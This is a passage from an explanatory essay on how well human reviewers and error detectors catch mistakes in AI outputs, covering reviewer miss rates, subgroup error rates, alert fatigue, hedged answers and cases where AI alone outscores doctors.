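Users may overlook more than a third of errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), medical trainees who tried to detect AI hallucinations were right only 55% of the time, and 44% in complex cases.

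Checking every output leaves fewer errors than checking only the flagged ones, but the extra checks find few errors for the effort. The 9,395 unflagged outputs contain 28 errors, of which the checker would find about 19, or one in every 500 checks, compared with one in every eight checks among the flagged outputs. Someone who goes hundreds of checks without finding an error will probably start to miss more than a third of the errors.

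The company could instead have a second person check the flagged outputs. If the two people miss errors independently, only a ninth of the flagged errors will get past both, and the total left will fall from 65 to about 40. If they miss the same errors, the second check won't catch any more. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about language models that give doctors a second opinion.

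In a simulation of SNAP, the US food-aid programme, the reviewers' accuracy mattered about as much as the AI's detection rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) initially assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, lowering either figure to 60% left 17 jurisdictions meeting the target for payment errors. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, which can find types of error the AI cannot detect, 25 jurisdictions met the target with the weaker detector and 24 with the weaker reviewers.

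A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The second system likely needed less review because its uncertainty was a better guide to its errors.

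### When an average error rate misleads

The 140 errors may not be spread evenly across users. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are transcripts for people with a speech disorder, and these contain 95 of the errors. Their error rate is 9.5%, while everyone else's is 0.5%, but the average is still 1.4%. The measured gap for aphasia was much smaller, but a company that looks only at its average wouldn't notice either gap.

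The detector's average can be misleading in the same way. It could catch 80% of the errors by finding all 45 among the other speakers and 67 of the 95 among people with the disorder, the smaller group. All 28 missed errors would then affect that group. The company needs to measure errors, misses and false alarms separately for each group, which requires enough checked examples from each.

One error can also affect many people at once, as the false closure of the A9 did. If all 140 errors are the same false answer about a shop's refund rule, a detector that responds to the content of the answer may flag all of them or none. With an 80% chance of recognising this error, it would still miss 28 on average, but the actual number missed would be either 0 or 140.

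Sampling works better against a shared error, because finding one instance reveals the others. A random sample of 200 outputs has about a 94% chance of containing at least one of the 140. But the company has to sample soon enough. A monthly check would have been useless on the A9, where the damage occurred over one weekend.

### The case against more warnings

The most obvious drawback of warnings is that people start to ignore them. In the example, 493 of the 605 flags, or 81%, are false alarms. If the system improves until only 14 outputs in 10,000 are wrong but the detector stays the same, the detector will flag about 510 outputs, of which 11 are wrong. A user who has dismissed 45 false warnings in a row will probably dismiss the next one too. Google's engineers had this problem with their own alerts.

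Most of the evidence on chatbots is about warnings that are too general. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Lin and colleagues likewise consider it ineffective for a navigation device to tell drivers to pay attention every time they switch it on.

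More specific help worked better. Links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. These results support replacing vague warnings with specific ones, but they don't show how long people would keep paying attention if the specific ones were often false.

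Wrong warnings can also cause new errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors overall.

Another objection is that hedged answers are less useful. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding "I'm not sure, but" to answers reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The hedge also led some people to reject right answers, lowering participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, but it raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong.

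These figures give a rough idea of when to hedge. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, the hedge changes the user's expected accuracy, in percentage points, by

8.4q − 3.0(1 − q)

This is above zero when q is more than about 26%. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, hedging every answer would therefore make its users slightly less accurate, but hedging only the doubtful answers could help them.

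The strongest argument for using a system without warnings is that it may still do better than people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study with similar results for members of the public, in which people with a language model's help identified medical conditions less often than the model did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources.

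If people often reject good answers and accept bad ones, requiring them to approve every output could make the results worse. But written cases are easier for a model than real patients, because someone has already chosen and recorded the relevant facts. An average score doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are, or whether a doctor would have caught them. A hospital could use the model's answers in most cases and send the uncertain ones to a doctor, but only if the system flagged which answers were uncertain.
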